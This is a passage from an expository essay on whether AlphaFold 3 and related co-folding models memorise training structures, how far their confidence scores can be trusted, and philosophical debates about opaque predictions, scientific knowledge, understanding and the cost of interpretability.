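For comparison, the team ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

| Change to the pocket | AlphaFold 3's prediction | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound |
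|---|---|---|
| None | Correct position | 0.61 |
| All glycine | Same way of binding, slightly less precise | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | Position altered, but still drawn to the old pocket | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | Still in the old pocket | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weak evidence against AlphaFold 3, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and stays bound nearly half the time in the simulations. The other two results are much stronger evidence, since no ATP should remain, and several of the models' predictions had atoms overlapping in impossible ways. Three of the four models tested also kept the ligand in place in MEK1, an enzyme complex that none of them had trained on.

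Masters and colleagues repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the ligand in its original position, depending on the change, compared with 78% when the pocket was unchanged. Disrupting the pocket reduced the share by a third to nearly a half, much less than chemistry would lead us to expect.

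AlphaFold 3 responded better to some changes in the ligand. When the team blocked glucose's hydrogen-bonding groups in six steps, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, whereas in the simulations binding had almost vanished after the second step. When the team replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 partly displaced the molecule once it carried three positive charges. This is consistent with the evidence that related networks represent charge internally, but the effect of charge was too weak to overcome the association between ATP and the pocket.

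Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because a database search with the mutated sequence probably finds the same related proteins as before. The alignment, on which AlphaFold 3 depends heavily, would then still reflect a protein with an intact pocket.

### Too little response to mutation

A machine learning model is usually called brittle when a small change to its input changes its output too much. For example, altering a few pixels can make a program mislabel a photograph. Masters and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in AlphaFold 2, where small, biologically plausible mutations greatly changed the predicted structure. Their own results show the opposite failure, in which a large change to the input has too little effect on the output.

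In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) looked for this failure in whole proteins. They took 200 proteins released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, half single chains and half complexes of several chains. Half of each group had relatives in the training data. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage, such as a large polar amino acid for a small oily one. They favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core.

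They compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original protein, using the TM-score. A score of 0.5 or more usually means that two structures have the same fold. Single chains kept their predicted fold on average even with 40% of their amino acids replaced, as did more than 40% of the multi-chain complexes, though the contacts between chains changed after far fewer replacements. AlphaFold 3's average confidence also fell slowly, from 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids replaced to 0.62 with 20%. It dropped below 0.6, which researchers commonly treat as the threshold for high confidence, only when 40% of the amino acids were replaced.

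The way the team built the alignments could have produced this result. For the substitutions, they changed only the protein's own sequence and kept the original alignment of its relatives, so AlphaFold 3 still received a full description of the undamaged family. As a check, they repeated the database search for every mutated sequence. The new alignments made little difference, and the predictions changed slightly less than before. The result therefore holds for ordinary use of the program, but the alignment could still be the cause, since a new search can find the same relatives.

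The predictions of ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed much more, diverging sharply from the originals between 20% and 40% mutation. Nobody knows whether the changed predictions were correct, but the contrast suggests that AlphaFold 3's predictions changed less partly because it uses an alignment.

Feldman and colleagues think that AlphaFold 3 may rely heavily on memorised structures. They have strong evidence that its predictions are insensitive to mutations, but inferring memorisation from this has weaknesses. Nobody measured the mutants' true structures, and related natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ. For example, myoglobin and the chains of haemoglobin share a fold, although only about a quarter of their amino acids match. The team replies that evolution kept only the differences the fold can tolerate, whereas they chose their mutations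 to be destructive. This is a good reply when 40% of the amino acids are mutated, because most of those mutants would probably not fold at all, but it is weaker at 5%.

The team came closest to a test with a known answer with 15 proteins that switch between two folds. They mutated the regions that experimenters had found to control the switch, and AlphaFold 3's predictions mostly stayed the same. But the substitutions followed the team's own scheme, so nobody had observed how these particular mutants behave.

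Proteins without relatives in the training data behaved just like familiar ones, which is a more serious difficulty for the memorisation account. If AlphaFold 3 were recalling particular proteins, the familiar ones should have resisted mutation more. "Relatives" here means proteins with similar sequences, however, and proteins with unrelated sequences can have similar shapes. The team found that AlphaFold 3's confidence in single chains rose with the similarity between the true structure and the closest one in the older PDB (r = 0.39), but had almost no relation to sequence similarity (r = 0.03). The structural correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Feldman and Skolnick proposed fold recognition in *AlphaInterp*, and it fits these results better than recall of individual proteins does.

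The PDB contains mostly stable proteins, so AlphaFold 3 trained on hardly any examples of a mutation destroying a fold. This may explain its insensitivity to mutations even if it memorised nothing. The model also has to output a structure for every sequence, and its only way to indicate that a protein probably won't fold is to lower its confidence.

### New ligands for a well-studied protein

The best evidence that co-folding models can handle new cases comes from Mac1, part of a protein of the Covid-19 virus and a possible target for antiviral drugs. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested the models against structures they had determined but not published. They had structures for 551 ligands bound to Mac1, of which 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the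 ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. A docking program, DOCK3.7, placed 40%, even though the team gave it an experimental structure of the protein.

AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. This seems to contradict Škrinjar's result, but the two teams measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical formulas, and Škrinjar's team found that such comparisons miss cases where chemically different ligands bind in nearly the same way. Up to 326 of the Mac1 group's earlier molecules were public before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families. AlphaFold 3 could have learned from the public molecules how ligands usually sit in Mac1's binding pocket.

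Some details support that reading. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings, yet it often placed ligands correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. A model that calculated positions from the forces between atoms would be very unlikely to do this so often. The ability is still valuable to a chemist improving a drug that binds to a well-studied protein, however the program achieves it.

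The advantage disappeared when Kim's team asked which molecules bind at all. They used 2,340 molecules that chemists had tested in the laboratory after earlier docking searches had identified them as candidates for three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores separated binders from non-binders only slightly better than chance for two of the proteins and slightly worse than chance for the third. The docking scores did clearly better on all three, though the comparison favored docking because it had selected most of the molecules.

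Two studies of other molecules also complicate the memorisation account. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (Fromm, Ludaic and Elofsson, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on 110 antibodies bound to their targets. Its accuracy correlated only weakly (0.32) with similarity to structures in the training data, and some of its good predictions had no detectably similar structure there. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large family of receptors, and found no clear relation between training similarity and accuracy. However, the model often placed ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor in the usual pocket, which the team attributes to an imbalance in the training data. Some of these researchers work for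 Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting such errors.

### How far to trust the confidence scores

Errors on unfamiliar molecules would matter less if the models reliably flagged them. A confidence score can help a researcher choose the best of several predictions for one complex, and it can indicate whether the chosen prediction is likely to be right.

The scores are a poor guide for choosing among predictions of the same complex. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined seven co-folding models in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, with 25 predictions for each complex. The prediction with the highest score had a correct ligand position 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one taken at random. The choice often made no difference, because in about three-quarters of cases all 25 predictions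 were right or all were wrong.

Confidence scores separate correct from incorrect predictions better across different complexes than among predictions for the same complex. Across complexes, a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fromm's team found the same contrast for antibodies, where confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across complexes (0.80) but weakly among predictions for the same complex (0.28). EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* adds that when AlphaFold 3 predicts structure in a region that has no fixed shape, the score there is usually very low.

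Broster and colleagues got a better warning signal by ignoring the scores and measuring how well a model's 25 predictions agree. For each predicted ligand position, they took the distances δ to the three most similar ones, capped each distance at 2 Å, and averaged over all N predictions:

S = 1 − (1/3N) ΣΣ min(δ, 2)/2

If every position has three neighbours at a distance of 0.5 Å, then S = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. In about 87% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher S. Researchers can use this method to detect many of a black box's errors without knowing how the model works, but they cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

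### Is the better predictor less biased?

Dayan accepted that bias was a problem, but told Spinney that people are biased too, in ways that are harder to "interrogate or correct". He added that if a machine predicts better than a theory, we can hardly call the machine more biased.

The mutation tests are a good example of the interrogation he had in mind. Feldman's team ran 1,800 altered sequences through the same program and compared the results. Nobody could examine a biochemist's intuition so thoroughly. Correcting the flaws has been less successful so far. Boltz-1's developers greatly reduced its physically impossible predictions by steering it with simple physical rules, but it still depended on familiar complexes. IsoDDE's results are more encouraging.

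Dayan's appeal to accuracy works only if the test cases represent the cases we care about. On PoseBusters, a common co-folding benchmark, AlphaFold 3 scored about 81%, while a standard docking program scored about 60% even when given the pocket's location. But PoseBusters does not represent new drug targets well. Škrinjar's team found that 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data.

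The mix of complexes in a benchmark can determine which method scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a network succeeds on 90% of familiar complexes and 25% of unfamiliar ones, while a physical method succeeds on 60% of both. If 87% of the benchmark's complexes are familiar, the network scores 0.87 × 90 + 0.13 × 25, or about 82%, and easily beats the physical method. If only half are familiar, the network scores 57.5% and loses. The network is more biased in both cases, because its errors fall mainly on unfamiliar complexes, but only the second test reveals this.

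Docking programs do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes only when they have the protein's true bound shape, which a researcher with a new target does not have. When Škrinjar's team gave a docking program AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, the program also did worse on unfamiliar complexes, because the predicted pockets were often slightly the wrong shape for the ligand.

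## Whether opaque predictions count as knowledge, and what explanation costs

Janet Thornton, a structural biologist at the European Bioinformatics Institute, told Spinney that what AlphaFold does "is also discovery". She gives her reasons in *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, a podcast by the journalist Vivien Marx. Thornton accepts that AlphaFold reveals nothing about the steps by which a protein chain folds. But she thinks much of science consists of observing things, learning from them and using that knowledge to make predictions, as weather forecasters do.

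The comparison is imperfect, because conventional weather forecasts come from equations for the motion of air, and biologists have no comparable equations for folding. Whether Thornton is right depends on what AlphaFold is supposed to have discovered. Someone who discovers a protein's shape has to know that the protein has it, but needs an explanation only to discover why the chain takes that shape. People often know that something is true without being able to explain it, as doctors know that paracetamol reduces fever though nobody knows exactly how.

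### A trilemma about untested predictions

Experimenters have checked only a small share of AlphaFold's predictions. The philosopher Daria Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether the unchecked ones are scientific knowledge, and considers three claims that are each plausible:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
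- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of finding it out.

These claims cannot all be true. If AlphaFold's prediction for some untested protein is scientific knowledge, it must follow from a principle of folding that is also scientific knowledge. But nobody can state a principle that yields AlphaFold's predictions. If one exists, it is in the network's weights, where Zakharova thinks nobody can access it. The principle would then be strongly opaque, and so not scientific knowledge.

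Zakharova uses a lottery to support the demand for a known principle. If one ticket in a million wins, a ticket-holder can be almost certain of losing but does not know that this ticket will lose. AlphaFold's record of accuracy likewise seems to justify confidence in a single prediction without giving knowledge that it is correct. Suppose 95% of its predictions for some class of proteins are correct, and a biologist uses 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would be odd to say the biologist knows each of the 20 structures when at least one is probably wrong.

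The lottery is a poor model of AlphaFold's best predictions, because a ticket-holder has the same evidence whether the ticket wins or loses, whereas AlphaFold's output depends on the protein. A natural protein with a different shape would usually have led to a different prediction. Biologists also say they know structures found by experiment, even though experiments are fallible. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold was usually more accurate than nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard experimental method.

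The lottery argument is much stronger for mutated proteins. AlphaFold 3 often predicts the same fold after damaging mutations, so a biologist may get the same output whether or not the protein still folds.

Zakharova's own solution is to accept that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know things that no individual scientist currently knows. On this view, a result in a reviewed library book is still scientific knowledge even if nobody remembers it. Bird counts something as scientific knowledge if people could state it as a proposition, procedures such as peer review make it likely to be true, and it feeds into further research. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets these conditions because it influences research through the predictions, even though researchers never see it.

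The library example does not support such a strong conclusion. Anyone can read the forgotten book, and Bird himself says that knowledge plays its social role mainly through access. Reviewers have examined AlphaFold's predictions, but they cannot review a principle that nobody has stated. Zakharova also leaves open whether AlphaFold has found the real principle of folding or only useful shortcuts. The solution depends on which it is, because a false principle is not knowledge. AlphaFold 3's failures on unfamiliar ligands and mutated proteins suggest that it relies at least partly on shortcuts.

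The "no miracles" argument holds that science's predictive success would be miraculous if its theories were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that if this reasoning is sound, it also applies to systems such as AlphaFold 2. An experiment that Nielsen reports gives their case some support. The developers of OpenFold, the reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data and retrained the network from scratch. It still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, so it had learned something that carries over to new shapes. But a network could learn such reliable regularities without having a true account of folding.

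"Strongly opaque" may also be too strong a description. Lu's team has already worked out part of what related networks compute.

A critic could escape the trilemma by relaxing the demand for a known principle and accepting untested predictions if well-tested methods produced them from enough data. Zakharova replies that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable, and leaves knowledge based on a principle that is not itself knowledge. This reply assumes that tested reliability is not enough, which is the point in dispute.

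### Tested reliability and useful hypotheses

According to computational reliabilism, a view the philosophers Durán and Formanek put forward in 2018, researchers may believe the result of a computation if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy results, even when nobody can follow the steps. They establish that reliability by checking the code, comparing results with known cases, varying the assumptions and consulting experts. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point out that philosophers of experiment have long said much the same about instruments such as microscopes.

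Zakharova objects that researchers cannot run such checks on a protein whose structure nobody knows. But every test supports conclusions about untested cases that are similar enough to the tested ones. *Of opaque oracles*, a paper on AlphaFold 2, defends relying on the program in contexts where competent and trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable. CASP showed this for the shapes of many natural proteins, but not for ligands in unfamiliar pockets, where AlphaFold 3 usually failed.

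Doboszewski and Elder are stricter, and would trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Many different images would fit its sparse data, so the astronomers reconstruct each image with several algorithms. They accept the bright ring because the algorithms consistently produce it, and they treat bright spots that move from one reconstruction to another as artefacts. Experiments and physics-based programs can provide such checks on AlphaFold's predictions.

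Eamon Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives opaque outputs a more modest role. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they establish them. A black box is harmless in the context of discovery if scientists then establish the idea by other means. One of Duede's examples is the knot theorem, whose proof does not depend on the network that suggested the theorem.

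In another example, geophysicists divided the ground into small cells and trained a neural network to predict which cells would have an aftershock. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. They then compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities describing stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant, and none of them was among the network's inputs or outputs. Geophysicists can judge a theory based on these quantities by ordinary standards, without knowing how the network works.

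Duede's view does not help Thornton much, though. In a footnote, Duede cites protein folding as a case where opacity does block justification, because researchers treat the network's outputs as findings. Duede considers accuracy on test data useful support, but less than most disciplines demand. This standard may be too high for protein structures. As Nielsen explains, experimental structures also depend on long chains of theory and inference. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually start with a guess at the structure and then fit it to the measurements, and some now use an AlphaFold prediction as the guess.

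If AlphaFold's predictions are only hypotheses, they can still be very valuable. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, model the decision to investigate a hypothesis as a balance of benefits and costs. In simplified form:

Worth of investigating = Σ Pr(o) × [V(o) − C(o)]

The sum covers three outcomes o: researchers accept the hypothesis, reject it or remain undecided. Pr is the probability of each outcome, V its scientific value and C its cost. Suppose that accepting a structure is worth 10 units, rejecting one is worth 2, remaining undecided is worth nothing, and every test costs 4. For a guess with a 10% chance of acceptance and a 70% chance of rejection, the sum is 1 + 1.4 − 4 = −1.6, so the guess is not worth testing. For an AlphaFold prediction with an 80% chance of acceptance and a 10% chance of rejection, the sum is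 8 + 0.2 − 4 = 4.2. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn that cheap and fast predictions can also make scientists overrate ideas not worth pursuing.

Scientists seem to treat AlphaFold's predictions sometimes as hypotheses and sometimes as facts. Several biologists told Nielsen that nobody would take a prediction as true on its own, but that it can save months of work. Zakharova describes drug developers who design molecules to fit a predicted structure and later test the molecules but never the structure itself. In effect, they use the prediction as a fact. If tested reliability is enough for knowledge, Thornton is right that AlphaFold has discovered the shapes of many natural proteins.

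### What it would take to understand folding

Knowing the shapes of millions of proteins does not explain why they have those shapes. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle whose predictions are always right, and say scientists would still want to understand how it makes them. They borrow a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

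Newton's theory of gravity meets this standard. From a = GM/r², anyone who knows a little algebra can see that doubling the distance cuts the acceleration to a quarter. AlphaFold does not meet it, because a biologist who wants its prediction for a new sequence has to run the program, and having seen a thousand earlier predictions helps little in anticipating the next. Krenn and colleagues therefore called AlphaFold an oracle, though they said it might help people reach understanding in future.

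They also give an example of a computation that did lead to understanding. Researchers simulating ammonia (NH₃) under high pressure found a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, instead of the dense NH₃ they expected. They recognised a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, in which one molecule passes a proton to another:

2NH₃ → NH₂⁻ + NH₄⁺

Chemists can now apply the idea to other substances under pressure without running a simulation. No one has used AlphaFold's structures to find a comparable principle of folding.

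According to Doboszewski and Elder's summary, the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks a complex, opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon. She attributes the limits on that understanding to "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than to opacity.

Plenty of evidence links AlphaFold's predictions to the finished shapes of natural proteins, but very little links its computation to the physical process of folding. On Sullivan's view, then, AlphaFold can help biologists understand things that depend on a protein's shape, but not how the protein reaches that shape. Thornton mentions an enzyme's catalytic site, where the chemical reaction happens. Its structure gives biologists insight into how the enzyme works, even though the real protein is always moving. Spinney's complaint that AlphaFold explains nothing is fair about folding, but a predicted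 shape can still help explain other things.

The two standards can also give different results. De Regt and Dieks's criterion, as Krenn and colleagues state it, does not require a theory to be true, so an elegant but mistaken theory of folding could meet it. Sullivan's standard would exclude that theory because it requires evidence. A good explanation of folding would have to meet both standards.

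Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, argues that Sullivan's account does not go far enough, because people often do not know what a network has learned. The evidence includes a 2018 experiment in which physicists trained a network to tell whether particle collisions had produced known or new particles. Physicists make this distinction partly by working out the masses of short-lived intermediate particles. When the team statistically removed information about these masses from the data, the network failed, which suggests that it had been inferring the masses from the data.

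The experiment worked because the physicists already knew which quantity to remove. Researchers can test AlphaFold the same way for ideas they already have, such as the role of electric charge, but a folding principle nobody has thought of would be much harder to find.

### The price of an interpretable model

Explainable AI methods are meant to make a model's outputs intelligible to people. Spinney asks how much predictive power scientists would give up for this. She cites the neuroscientists Bingni Brunton and Michael Beyeler, who suggested in 2019 that insisting on interpretable models might have kept neuroscientists from insights that emerge only from very large datasets. But they also thought that doctors, patients and companies would need explanations they could trust before such insights could lead to drugs and devices. These views are compatible, since a scientist can use a black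 box to find a treatment and still owe patients an explanation of it.

Sumit Chopra, who works on AI in healthcare at New York University, gave Spinney the example of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in which a scanner records radio signals from the body and a computer turns them into a picture. Collecting enough signals for a good picture takes time, but detecting a disease doesn't require all of them. Chopra's group trained a model to select a subset of the raw data that is enough for an accurate diagnosis. He said radiologists and patients are still more comfortable with a picture.

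A full picture lets a radiologist check the model's diagnosis independently, but it requires a longer scan. That check matters more when a mistake could be fatal. The picture does not explain the diagnosis, however, and a network that diagnoses cancer from a full picture can be just as opaque as one that uses raw signals. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases.

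In a 2019 paper that Doboszewski and Elder discuss, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people can usually build a model that is intelligible from the start and about as accurate as a black box. Doing so mainly requires work from specialists who know the subject. The Princeton study of gambles and the aftershock study fit her argument fairly well, because in both, an interpretable account came close to matching the opaque network.

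Other scientists are less confident. The particle physicists Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson wrote in 2018 that researchers should generally expect a trade-off when they use neural networks. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), Wetzel, Ha and colleagues say that simpler models are easier to interpret but capture only relatively simple relations. If so, how much researchers give up for interpretability depends on whether the phenomenon follows a rule simple enough for people to grasp.

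Protein structure prediction is a hard case for Rudin's argument. Specialists had worked on it for decades, some using explicit physical rules. Through the 2010s, the winners of CASP typically scored between 30 and 50 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored 87. An equally accurate interpretable model may be possible, but Rudin's examples from other fields do not show that it is.

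In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) analysed 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025 that mention machine-learning techniques. They found that opaque predictive methods were displacing interpretable ones in the health and social sciences, where researchers had traditionally valued interpretability. From 2015, this was mainly because of deep neural networks. After 2022, commercial models added another kind of opacity, because companies keep their data and methods secret. These figures don't show whether an interpretable model would have done as well.

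Rudin also warns against explaining a black box after it has been built. A common method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation gives the same answer in 90% of cases, then in the other 10% it explains an answer the black box never gave. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways. Journalists at ProPublica used such an imitation to argue that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders in the United States will reoffend, was biased against black people. Rudin objects that the imitation reproduced the program's results but did not show how the program reached them.

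Mechanistic interpretability avoids much of this problem because researchers study the original network instead of an imitation. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, distinguishes between analysing a finished system and building one so that it never becomes opaque. Analysing a finished network doesn't reduce its accuracy, because its weights don't change. Experiments like those of Lu's team do alter the computation, but only temporarily.
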